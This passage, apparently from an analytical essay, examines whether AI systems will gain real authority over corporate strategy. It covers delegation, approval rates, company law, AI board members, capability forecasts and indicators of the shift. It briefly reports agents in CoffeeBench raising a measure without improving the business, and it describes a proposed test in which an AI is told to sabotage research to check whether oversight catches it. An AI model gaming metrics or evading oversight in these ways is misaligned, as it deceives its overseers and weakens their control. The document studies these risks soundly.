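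Their model has a boss with formal authority and a subordinate who proposes projects. Let *E* be the chance that the boss learns enough to judge the projects and *e* the chance that the subordinate does. An informed boss picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, the boss approves the proposal, provided their interests are close enough that approving it is better for her than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

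Suppose the retail chain's directors can investigate 30% of proposals properly, and its software has enough information to judge 90% of them. The software then has real authority over 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the decisions. If it produces three times as many proposals and the directors have no more time, they can investigate only 10%. The software's share then rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, even though the board's rules haven't changed and no director has agreed to give the software more power.

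Aghion and Tirole identify several sources of real authority, including overload and urgency. A boss who must answer by the evening has less time to learn about the alternatives. In their theory, close supervision also reduces a subordinate's effort, because someone who expects the boss to overrule a proposal has less reason to work on it. Software doesn't have this problem, so a board has less reason to limit its checks on software's work.

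### Ninety-eight approvals

Suppose a manager at the chain approves 98 of 100 recommendations from its software. She may be right to trust it, or she may be approving them without thinking. The table shows three managers with this record.

| | Faulty recommendations | Faulty ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Faulty ones approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bruno | 20 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
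| Carla | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Ana, Bruno and Carla each approve 98% of an AI system's recommendations. Ana checks carefully and trusts good software. Bruno notices only the most obvious faults and lets 18 others through. Carla rejects two recommendations at random to look diligent. Anyone who wants to tell them apart has to know which recommendations were faulty. That is fairly easy to find out for stock orders, but for an acquisition it may never be clear whether a bad result came from a faulty recommendation or bad luck.

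A high approval rate can hide a manager's influence. If the software has learned that a manager always refuses to sell below cost, it may stop proposing such sales, and she will approve nearly everything because the proposals already reflect her preferences. The rate also counts all decisions equally. A manager who approves 98 small orders and rejects two acquisitions has a 98% approval rate, but she has kept control of the decisions that matter most.

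The American investment firm General Atlantic has published a similar figure. Its AI system Ada advises a five-person investment committee but has no vote, and it agrees with the committee 80–90% of the time, according to Capgemini Research Institute. The agreement rate doesn't show how much influence Ada has. If the committee turns down nine proposals in ten, a system that rejected everything would agree with it 90% of the time. It would be more informative to know how often members changed their minds after seeing Ada's advice, and how those investments turned out.

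### Who can be a director

Company law mostly governs formal authority. Section 141(b) of the General Corporation Law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, so an AI system can't be one. The rule doesn't cover limited liability companies, which don't need a board, and it doesn't restrict what advice a corporation's directors receive.

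Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The section describes such an expert as a "person", so it is unclear whether a director who relies directly on a language model is protected. A director who relies on an officer's report that a model helped to write is probably safer.

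Delaware's courts also expect directors to inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute presentation. A board that approved a merger because its software recommended it could face the same criticism. But Delaware responded to the case by allowing companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, so the threat of a lawsuit may do little to stop boards from approving recommendations without scrutiny.

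Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires only that at least one of a company's directors be a natural person. The others can be legal persons, such as companies. Software is neither, so it can't be a director in Britain either, but a company that uses software to make its decisions could in principle be one. Parliament passed a stricter rule against corporate directors in 2015, but for years the government did not bring it into force.

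British law also recognises shadow directors, people whose instructions a company's directors usually follow, and applies many of a director's duties to them. The definition excludes people who only give professional advice, and an AI system can't qualify because it isn't a legal person. The law is less clear about a board that routinely follows software controlled by another company. The British Act also requires directors to exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, but it doesn't specify how thoroughly they must check advice from a machine.

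### Human oversight and dismissal

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Supervisors must also be able to watch for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties, so they do not yet bind employers.

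The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, promotion and dismissal, but not mergers, market entry or the division of capital between business units. It would therefore require more human oversight if the chain used AI to choose a shop assistant than a country to enter. That makes sense for a law meant to protect people's safety and rights, but it leaves most corporate strategy outside these duties. Even for hiring, the Act doesn't specify how often supervisors must disagree with the system, so Bruno could meet the formal requirements if he had the right training and the power to overrule it.

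Europe's data protection law comes closer to regulating who actually makes a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A company therefore can't avoid the rule simply by having a person give final approval. But the rule protects individuals, so it wouldn't usually apply to a strategic decision such as whether to enter the Portuguese market.

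California's 2026 measure against dismissal by AI alone also depends on what counts as a human decision. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Where an employer relied mainly on such a system, the bill would also have required a human reviewer to consider other relevant information. Without such a requirement, an employer can let AI recommend every dismissal and have a manager approve them all. People at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker in San Francisco, so a ban on dismissal by AI alone would probably not have prevented it.

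### AI board members and a virtual minister

Several organisations have given AI systems leadership titles that suggest more power than the systems have. International Holding Company, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, gave a system called Aiden Insight a place on its board in 2024. Capgemini Research Institute describes it as a non-voting observer that helps directors assess risks and monitor compliance, so its role is advisory. Aiden could still have real authority if directors lacked the time to check its analysis, but the appointment doesn't show whether they have that time.

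Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in 2025 that its AI system SKAI would have a vote on its board. Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to serve on a board, so it is unclear whether SKAI's vote has the same legal force as a director's.

Even a valid vote would rarely decide the outcome. On a board of eight people and one AI system, the system's vote is decisive only if the people split four to four. If each person were equally likely to vote for or against a proposal, this would happen 27% of the time, but boards usually agree much more than that. If each person had a 90% chance of voting in favour, the system would have the deciding vote in about one case in 200. SKAI's influence probably depends more on whether its analysis persuades the other directors before they vote.

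In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister. Diella had started as an assistant on the government's website for public services, and Rama said it would gradually take over decisions about public tenders. The presidential decree on his new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so formal authority stayed with a person.

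If Diella does choose the winning bids, it could have considerable authority over who receives public money. But comparing bids against published criteria is closer to an operational decision than a strategic one, because tenders are frequent and the criteria are set in advance. Officials would still decide whether Albania needs a new road, how much to spend on it, and whether a low price should matter more than the quality of the work.

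## Whether success in operations leads to control of strategy

AI systems make many operational decisions and advise on some strategic ones. Some researchers expect them to gain control of strategy as they improve, while others think strategy is too different from operations for that to happen, or that people will refuse to hand it over. A system controls strategy if it has real authority over strategic decisions, even if a board still signs them.

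### Longer tasks

The tasks that agents can finish get longer each year. If this growth continues, agents should eventually be able to do all the work of carrying out a company's strategy, which takes years. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. Seven doublings of 16 hours would give 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work.

The table shows when agents would reach a horizon of one working year if the horizon doubled every seven months, as in METR's original study, or every four, which is close to METR's January 2026 estimate for models released since 2023. The second row assumes that the 50% horizon stays 10.7 times as long as the 80% horizon, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5. The 80% horizon would therefore need another 3.4 doublings to reach a working year after the 50% horizon does.

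| Success rate on a year's work | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |
| 80% | 42 months (September 2029) | 73 months (April 2032) |

Agents could handle tasks that take a working year earlier, because 16 hours is only a lower bound. They could also take much longer to get there, because a trend in tasks of minutes and hours may not continue up to a working year. METR would need new tasks to find out.

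Completing long tasks does not show that an AI system can make strategic decisions. The horizon measures hours of human work, and a strategic decision may take few hours. The retail chain's directors might spend 64 hours deciding whether to enter Portugal and then wait three years for the result. A 64-hour horizon is only two doublings away, but an agent that finished a 64-hour programming job would not have shown that it can choose a country, because a programmer can test code every hour and somebody has already decided that the program is worth writing.

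Nobody can specify every choice in a year of work in advance. An agent given a year-long job would have to decide what to build first, what to leave out and when to abandon an approach. Longer tasks will therefore probably require agents to do more planning, whether or not they are good at it.

### Fewer exceptions for managers

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explained why companies have layers of managers. Production workers learn to solve the easiest and most common problems, and specialists deal with the exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) added AI to this kind of model. Let *z* be the share of problems that a worker can solve alone, and *h* the time a manager needs to help with a problem the worker can't solve, as a fraction of the time the worker spends on a problem. One manager can then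 support 1 ÷ (*h* × (1 − *z*)) workers.

If *h* is 0.5, a manager can support 10 workers who solve 80% of their problems, 20 who solve 90%, or 40 who solve 95%. Each time AI halves the share of problems that workers can't solve, a company with the same amount of work needs half as many managers. Someone who expects AI to reach strategy can apply the same reasoning to each layer of management, until only the directors' decisions are left and AI begins to learn those too.

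The results in Ide and Talamàs only partly support this. AI that knows as much as ordinary workers moves people out of routine work and into problem-solving. AI that knows as much as the specialists pushes the least knowledgeable of them back into routine work. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases, because AI lets them apply their knowledge more widely. But in the model some people always know more than the AI, so it can't show whether AI will overtake directors.

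It also ranks all problems on one scale of difficulty, whereas *The Turing Valley* (2024) considers people and machines whose skills differ in kind. Suppose AI solves 60 of 100 problems and a person solves 50. On a single scale, the person can solve none of the 40 problems the AI fails to solve, because those are the hardest. If their skills differ in kind, the person might solve 30 of those 40, a success rate of 75% compared with 50% overall.

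A more serious weakness is that workers in models like Garicano's know when they have failed. Software can report an exception when it can't fill an order, but a saturated home market doesn't cause any order to fail. The chain's software could therefore reduce its exceptions to zero without anyone noticing that the home market is saturated, which is the company's largest problem.

Fewer exceptions could still shift real authority by making directors less able to question the software. Ide and Talamàs cite research on investment banks, where junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners as AI has taken over some of their tasks. If future directors never handle exceptions, they may know too little about the business to overrule a recommendation.

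### Pressure from competitors

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies may give up control because their rivals do. As AI becomes faster, cheaper and more capable than people, a company that insists on human review falls behind one that doesn't. Each company therefore delegates a little more, even if none wants the result.

Suppose the retail chain and its main rival each choose between having people review every decision and letting AI make them. The table gives the chain's yearly profit.

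| | Rival reviews | Rival delegates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain reviews | €10 million | €6 million |
| Chain delegates | €12 million | €8 million |

Whatever the rival does, the chain earns €2 million more by delegating. If both companies delegate for this reason, each earns €8 million instead of €10 million. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar process in whole societies, where people transfer authority in steps that are each reasonable but together weaken their ability to challenge decisions.

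The companies fall into this trap only if delegation is more profitable than review. If the software's bad decisions cost the chain an extra €3 million a year, it would earn €9 million or €5 million by delegating, depending on what its rival did, and in either case it would earn more by reviewing. Speed also matters less in strategy than in daily operations. A day's delay would ruin a nightly milk order, but a six-week review is only 2% of the five years between market entries. A rival that delegated its strategy would therefore have to gain from better decisions rather than faster ones, and there is little evidence so far that it would.

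In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it. People can organise against a technology or refuse to use it, and the prospect of losing control may provoke them to do so. This is a fair criticism, though Jedlička also lists lock-in, which would make delegation harder to undo, among the likely social mechanisms.

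*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against autonomous agents. A chain under competitive pressure would then need managers who use AI well, and would have no immediate reason to replace them. But if those managers let AI distort their judgments and still outperform everyone else, competition would reduce people's real authority even though they kept their jobs.

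### Making strategy verifiable

Felipe Csaszar, who helped run the tests with business plans and Kickstarter projects, makes the most direct case that AI can do strategy. His essay is one of seven in a debate that Csaszar and colleagues published in the journal *Strategy Science* in March 2026. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. Strategy means choosing actions now that will create value later, so it depends on foresight.
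2. A learning system improves only if it gets a clear signal of how well it has done. Chess provides one because somebody wins, but strategy has nothing comparable.
3. Researchers can create a signal with forecasting tests, comparisons of human and AI plans, and exams in abilities such as causal reasoning.
4. With that signal, computers can search through far more options than people can.

Csaszar proposes developing strategy with several AI agents, rather than having a chief executive ask a chatbot for the company's next move. One agent proposes a plan, another criticizes it, and others simulate competitors and customers. He points out that chess programs became superhuman by combining a rough way of judging positions with a search through enormous numbers of possible moves.

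A model can be useful even if it judges strategies only roughly. Suppose the true values of possible strategies follow a bell curve, and a model's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with them. The highest-scoring of 100 options will on average be 0.75 standard deviations better than a random one. With a million options, the gain is 1.46 standard deviations. A model whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 would reach 1.50 with only 100 options. Doubling the correlation therefore helps slightly more than searching 10,000 times as many options, which supports Csaszar's emphasis on the signal.

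Success in strategy is hard to measure. A chess program can follow each line of play exactly because the rules are fixed, but nobody has such rules for how Portuguese shoppers and rival grocers will behave. Csaszar suggests using forecasts of how share prices react to strategic announcements. These reactions come quickly, but they measure what investors think of a plan, so a system that learned from them might become good at proposing plans that investors like. Agents in CoffeeBench found ways to raise a measure without improving the business, and a strategic system could do the same with less chance that anyone would notice.

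For now, Csaszar recommends using AI where companies can verify results quickly and keeping human oversight where stakes are high and feedback is weak. This split is close to the one between operations and strategy, so he expects people to stay involved in strategy for the foreseeable future.

### Scarce and late feedback

Mari Sako of Oxford, another contributor, borrows the economist Daron Acemoglu's distinction between easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks. A task is easy to learn if an action has a simple link to a result that people can measure reliably. It is hard to learn if the right action depends on many circumstances or nobody knows what leads to success. Sako considers many strategic tasks hard to learn. An agent might therefore master every operational task at the retail chain and still learn little about strategy, since the chain would need 460 years to compare two ways of choosing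 countries.

However, a model can learn from many companies. If 500 chains each entered one country every five years, they would produce 100 entries a year. The 92 entries that the comparison needs would accumulate in about 11 months, though their results would still take several more years. The data would be much less reliable than data from a real experiment, because strong companies may choose different methods from weak ones, and companies tend to publicise their successes.

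Karim Lakhani of Harvard replies instead that AI should be compared with human experts, who also make mistakes. He cites a German study in which experienced dentists missed about 49% of the cases they were looking for. Directors get even less feedback than dentists, so scarce feedback is a reason to doubt directors' skill at strategy as well as AI's.

### The value of judgement

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper. They argue that this raises the value of human judgement, by which they mean working out how much each possible outcome is worth. A board, for example, can't make good use of a forecast unless it knows how much a loss would matter to it.

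Suppose the retail chain's Portuguese shops have a 50% chance of success. Success would earn the chain €10 million, and failure would cost it €12 million. After careful thought, the board might decide that the job losses make failure as bad as losing €60 million. Before thinking it over, the board considers it equally likely that it will value failure at a loss of €12 million or €60 million. The table shows how much the careful thought is worth when the forecasts are poor, good or perfect.

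| Forecast of success | Best choice if failure counts as €12 million | Best choice if failure counts as €60 million | Average gain from knowing which |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 50% | Stay at home | Stay at home | Nothing |
| 80% or 20%, equally often | Enter at 80% | Stay at home | €1 million |
| 100% or 0%, equally often | Enter at 100% | Enter at 100% | Nothing |

At a forecast of 80%, entering is worth €5.6 million under the lower valuation (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12) and −€4 million under the higher. A board that hasn't decided between the valuations would use their average and enter for an expected gain of €0.8 million. A board that has decided would enter only if it had chosen the lower valuation, for an average gain of €2.8 million across the two valuations. The difference is €2 million when the forecast is 80%, which happens half the time.

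Better forecasts therefore make judgement more valuable at first, but perfect forecasts make it useless in this example because the board never enters a market where it would fail. Judgement remains valuable even with perfect forecasts if every option has a drawback, such as when entering Portugal is certain to both raise profit and eliminate jobs at home.

*AI Automates Routine Management and Raises the Value of Leadership* (Jourdan, 2026) describes a similar "subtraction effect". As AI takes over monitoring, scheduling and first drafts of analysis, setting direction and building trust become a larger part of an executive's value. The evidence is weak because it consists of 45 interviews that are not statistically representative and ratings of management tasks by seven AI systems, which are poor judges of their own abilities.

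As judgement becomes more valuable, developers have more reason to automate it, so it won't necessarily remain human. A model can learn to predict what a board wants from the board's past choices. This works best for frequent decisions, such as which customers deserve a refund. For rare decisions, the model might have to infer the directors' priorities from minutes and speeches. If the directors then accept its guess without much thought, they have delegated some of the judgement to it, as well as the forecast.

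### The same model for every company

If every company can buy the same AI, it becomes a cost of doing business and gives none of them a lasting advantage. Csaszar attributes this objection to the strategy scholar Jay Barney and colleagues. Identical advice may even harm them. Suppose foreign grocers could together earn €60 million a year in Portugal, before fixed costs of €10 million each. Three entrants would make €10 million each, but ten would lose €4 million each, and a model that didn't account for its other customers could recommend Portugal to all ten.

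Csaszar replies that companies differ in how well they use a common technology. Many companies had access to the internet in 1995, but a few, such as Amazon and Google, understood its potential better and built businesses that were hard to copy. Lakhani also expects the advantage to go to companies that learn fastest. Amazon and Google are less convincing examples than they seem, because some companies with equally bold ideas about the internet went bankrupt.

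A better reply is that Barney's objection concerns profit rather than control. Supermarkets use similar software to reorder stock, and none gains much advantage over the others, but the software still decides the orders. Companies might hand strategy over to AI systems in the same way, to avoid falling behind.

One difference between strategy and reordering is that a strategy may work less well when rivals choose it too. Two grocers can use the same ordering formula without harming each other, but both may suffer if they enter the same new market. Companies therefore have a reason to use something their rivals lack, such as private data or directors with an unusual view of the problem. Sako thinks that a company's own way of framing problems, rather than its access to AI, can give it an advantage. That gives people a role, provided they frame problems better or at least differently.

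### Slow adoption and human control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change organisations over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use them, and reorganising work around them. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to change their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control, and more of their work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

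In an essay for the *Strategy Science* debate, the economist Aaron Chatterji gives more specific reasons to expect delay. A strategy has to fit a company's finances, marketing, sales and operations, and common AI tools have limited access to that context. Someone also has to persuade the chief executive and take responsibility for the result. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the essay appeared, though he wrote it as a professor at Duke University.

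Executives' expectations fit this account. In a 2024 survey that Jourdan cites, 43% of 600 chief executives believed AI could replace the CEO's job. But only about 1% of the executives Capgemini surveyed in 2025 expected AI's primary role to be making autonomous strategic decisions within three years. The questions and samples differ, but executives seem much more willing to believe AI could do the job than to plan on giving it that job.

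Slow adoption delays a shift in control but does not prevent it, and people may keep formal control while losing real control. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's theory of formal and real authority to AI advice. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the right to approve the decision. If the chain's software lists Portugal, Spain and Italy as options for expansion, the board can reject all three, but it is unlikely to choose to renovate its shops at home instead.

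The right to approve decisions matters less than the ability to change how they are made. Nobody can write instructions for every future situation, so *Behavioural feasible set* stresses who can adapt afterwards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to alter objectives, rules and authority. A board that can give the software a new goal, get a second opinion or run the company without it keeps more control than a board that can only approve or reject proposals. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore depends on whether companies preserve those abilities as they come to rely on AI.

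### What strategy scholars disagree about

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that strategy needs causal theories, and in his essay Felin flatly disagrees with Csaszar. He imagines a language model in 1633 trained on every scientific text of its time. If asked about Galileo, it would label the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun delusional, because most of its training text did. Felin adds that researchers in Zurich have now trained models only on old texts, and that these models reproduce the dominant beliefs of their period.

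The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Galileo had seen things through his telescope that few of those texts described, while the imaginary model had only the texts. An agent that can run experiments is in a better position than that model.

Felin's best evidence is a study of venture capital. Bonelli (2025) found that venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and similar tools invested more in companies that resembled past successes, and became less likely to back the unusual start-ups that later became rare major successes. This shows that a tool can improve ordinary predictions and still miss the most valuable opportunities. The finding may not apply to language models, since Bonelli studied a broader and mostly older class of tools.

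Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, doubts that Csaszar's signal exists for the largest decisions. A model can learn from past results for routine decisions, such as marketing campaigns, but it isn't clear what the correct answers in the training data would be when a decision depends on doing something new. Hullman also thinks that a company refines its goals while it works out a strategy, so if people don't take part, they have no reason to expect the finished plan to serve those goals.

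James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, is more concerned with how AI presents its advice. In experiments he describes, people who received one credible recommendation tended to adopt it without much thought. People were better at telling true information from false when they watched AI systems argue for positions on either side of their own. The same model could therefore weaken or strengthen the judgment of a company's directors, depending on how it presents its advice.

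Todd Zenger, who moderated the debate, concludes that the contributors disagree about what strategy is. If it means choosing the option with the highest measurable payoff, Csaszar's programme could succeed and AI's operational skills might carry over to strategy. If it also means deciding which problem to solve and which payoff matters, even a perfect score on his tests would cover only part of the work. Sako also asks whether people should hand over strategy even if AI becomes able to do it.

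### Past forecasts about managers

As computers began to take over clerical and production tasks in the 1950s and 1960s, several writers predicted what would happen to managers. In *Management in the 1980s*, Leavitt and Whisler (1958) expected large companies to become more centralised. Many middle managers would have more routine work and lower status, while top managers would take on more of the planning and innovation. Leavitt and Whisler therefore expected computers to strengthen human control of strategy at the top.

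In *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?* (1960), Herbert Simon expected that well before 1985 machines would be technically capable of performing every human function in an organisation. But he thought comparative advantage would determine who did what, so people would keep the work in which they were least inferior to machines. He still expected companies in 1985 to have human managers.

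Simon was wrong about the technology, since the computers of 1985 could not do most of a manager's work. Other writers had predicted, more crudely, that middle management would disappear by 1980. Drucker recalls in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization* that middle management began a twenty-year boom just as those predictions were spreading.

Leavitt and Whisler had a more mixed record. Many large companies did cut layers of middle management in the 1980s and 1990s, and by 1988 Drucker himself was predicting a decline. But researchers have found that information technology reduced the number of middle managers in some organisations and increased it in others. A company can use better information to let either headquarters or local managers decide more, so the technology alone doesn't determine the outcome.

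Computers took over a great deal of operational work in these decades without gaining control of strategy. This is good evidence that automating operations doesn't by itself lead to automated strategy, but weaker evidence about language models, which don't need someone to write a procedure first.

### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit AI forecasting group, describes a very fast transition in its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In the scenario, junior programmers struggle to find work in late 2026, while people who can manage teams of AI systems earn a great deal. In 2027, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and in one of the two endings political and business leaders come to depend on its advice. The scenario is one possible path, and the group has since revised its dates several times. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo,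 Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts expects a much slower change. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050.

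The forecasts differ partly because the groups are forecasting different milestones. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. That includes management, so AI could do nearly all programming and research for years without meeting the definition. The AI Futures Project focuses mainly on an earlier milestone, the automation of AI research.

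Fast and slow forecasts for management differ mainly in their assumptions about what happens after that milestone. In the AI Futures Project's account, automated researchers quickly build systems that are better at nearly everything, including the work of managers. This requires either that skill at tasks with quick feedback carries over to tasks without it, or that better systems need far less feedback to learn. Someone who doubts both can accept the shortest doubling time for software tasks and still expect that it will take years to see, from the results of market entries and mergers, whether AI is good at choosing them.

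## What observations would show a shift into strategy

AI systems could start making strategic decisions years before a company's accounts show whether that was wise. To detect the shift sooner, an observer can look at what the systems are able to do, how much companies let them decide, and whether laws and jobs change as a result. No single kind of evidence is enough, because owners might not entrust a company to a system that could run it, and a board might hand its decisions to a system that makes them badly.

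The table lists ten proposed indicators. Their thresholds are matters of judgment because there are no agreed values. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither of the two AI companies it discusses has said what level of automation in its own research would trigger limits.

| What to measure | Present reading | Value that would count as a shift | What else could produce it |
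| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit in unseen business simulations | Best models beat simple rules in CoffeeBench but not in the revised CEO-Bench | Average above experienced executives and a tuned baseline in 30 or more markets | A loophole in the simulator |
| Forecasts of what an action will change a year later | Almost no evidence | More accurate than executives on about 100 randomised actions | Actions too small to be strategic |
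| A real firm's profit over four quarters without human rescue | No verified case | Several firms, from a group announced in advance | People chose the business or paid some of its costs |
| Spending limits for agents | Luna received $100,000, but large purchases need approval | Agents at several large companies can make commitments that used to need the board | A large budget made up of small purchases |
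| Share of costly, irreversible decisions without review | No figure for companies | More than 10% | Managers split decisions or relabel them as routine |
| Override rates and their results | Some figures for programming | Managers rarely object and miss most planted faults | Planted faults that are harder to spot than real ones |
| Who chooses research priorities | People, according to OpenAI | AI first proposed most of the large projects that went ahead | Staff asked AI to write up their own ideas |
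| Company law | Delaware requires human directors | A major jurisdiction gives software a binding vote | A bid to attract technology companies |
| Directors' insurance and audit rules | Some insurers exclude AI claims | Insurers and auditors accept strategic decisions that no person approved | New terms that in practice cover only routine decisions |
| Number and pay of senior managers | Official figures don't separate companies by AI use | Both fall by a fifth compared with similar companies where people decide strategy | A recession, or fewer operational problems to manage |

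### Tests of ability

A fair simulation would use markets that neither the models nor the designers of the baseline had seen. It would give executives time to learn the controls, and it would compare average results instead of the best run. If the AI's average were half a standard deviation above the executives', the test would need about 32 AI runs and 32 executive runs for the gap to reach two standard errors. Researchers could also make the same agent wait a week, three months or a year to see its sales results. This would show whether an agent that decides well with quick feedback still does so when feedback is slow.

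To test forecasts of the effects of actions, the retail chain could ask an AI system and its executives to predict how each of 100 changes, such as a new shop layout, would affect profit over a year. It would make each change in a randomly chosen half of its shops and use the other half for comparison. A heatwave or a recession would affect both halves, so the difference in profit between them would mostly reflect the change.

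Larger decisions are much harder to test. About thirty years ago, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a betting market on whether a company would do better if it dismissed its chief executive. FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* puts the same question to AI forecasters, measuring performance by earnings per share three years ahead. The predicted differences between keeping and dismissing the executive were small compared with the uncertainty. They were stable when FutureSearch repeated the forecasts, but that doesn't show they were accurate.

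Checking such forecasts would take a very large sample, even if boards dismissed chief executives at random. If a dismissal typically changed earnings by a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 800 companies that dismissed their chief executive and 800 that didn't.

A test with a real firm needs a strict definition of rescue. The owner has rescued the firm if they notice a mistake, supply extra money or cover the agent's computing costs. An accountant's help doesn't count as a rescue if the agent hires the accountant and pays the bill, because that is part of managing the firm. The accounts should include every cost, and the owner should record each time a person steps in. The test gives stronger evidence about strategy if the agent also chose what to sell and where.

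### How much companies delegate

The most detailed public figures on delegation come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined about a million tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message). Claude classified the actions, of which about 0.8% seemed irreversible and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. These percentages don't show how many irreversible actions went unreviewed, because the 27% without visible human involvement could include all of the roughly 8,000 irreversible actions or none of them. Most of those 8,000 are probably far from strategic, since Anthropic's example is an email to a customer.

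Humans were involved in 67% of tool calls in complex tasks, compared with 87% in the simplest ones. Anthropic suggests this is partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. A strategic decision can take many steps to carry out, so a company that wants to keep control has to decide which steps need human involvement.

Approval figures alone can also overstate how much control users have given up. New users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble.

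Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can therefore accompany better results, but this is easier to establish in programming than in strategy, where results take years to appear.

A company can get an earlier answer by giving managers a few proposals with deliberate errors, such as a forecast that counts the same customers twice, and seeing how many they catch. Bruno and Ana both approved 98% of what they saw, but Bruno, who approved 18 of 20 faulty recommendations, would do badly on this test, while Ana would do well.

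*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related experiment in which a company tells an AI system to sabotage research and counts how often the company's oversight catches the attempt. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that this mostly tests automated monitoring and reveals less about whether people understand the work.

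To measure AI's role in setting research priorities, Chan and colleagues suggest surveying staff each time an AI company makes a high-stakes decision, such as launching a large training run. Staff would report whether AI supplied the initial options, whether managers adopted its recommendation largely unchanged, and how crucial its involvement was. The question about options is particularly useful because a system can steer a decision by choosing the options, even if people remain free to reject them. But staff may understate AI's part to protect their reputations, and companies have reason to keep the answers secret because the answers reveal strategy. No company is known to publish such a survey.

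There also seems to be no public series on how much money companies let agents commit. Most large organisations have a schedule that sets how much each manager can spend without asking someone more senior. Companies rarely publish theirs, but many public bodies do, including hospital trusts in England. A researcher could collect the published schedules every year and record when software first appears in them and with what limit. The limit on a single commitment matters more than the total budget, because an agent can spend €5 million on 10,000 orders of €500 without making one large decision.

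Written limits on an AI system may not match what it is allowed to do in practice. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies list which actions their systems can take without approval, but warn that managers may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without much thought.

### Law, insurance and jobs

Directors have legal reasons to keep a person's name on every important decision. In South Africa, directors who adopt a model's output as their own decision risk losing the law's protection for business judgments, according to Davison's *AI in the boardroom* (2026). Mondaq's *Board Oversight In The Age Of AI* argues that directors of Delaware companies should rely on the people who use and check an AI system, not on its output alone. In Britain, AI has neither added to nor changed directors' duties, according to Legal 500's *AI In The Boardroom* (2026).

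Some scholars want the law to go further. *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (Heminway, 2026) reviews an article by Zhaoyi Li suggesting that an AI agent could serve effectively in a decision-making role like a director's. A proposal in a law journal shows that scholars take the idea seriously, but it does not give software any power.

Insurers' decisions could be more informative because insurers risk their own money. Directors' liability insurance pays legal costs and some damages when someone sues directors over their decisions. An insurer that covered acquisitions no person had approved, at the usual price, would be risking its money on the software's judgment. Some insurers have instead moved to limit coverage. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad exclusion for AI-related claims that could apply to directors' policies. This is only weak evidence against a shift, since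 the exclusion also reflects fear of lawsuits over AI products that are faulty or oversold. Brokers publish indices of what directors' policies cost, but prices also depend on competition and the number of lawsuits.

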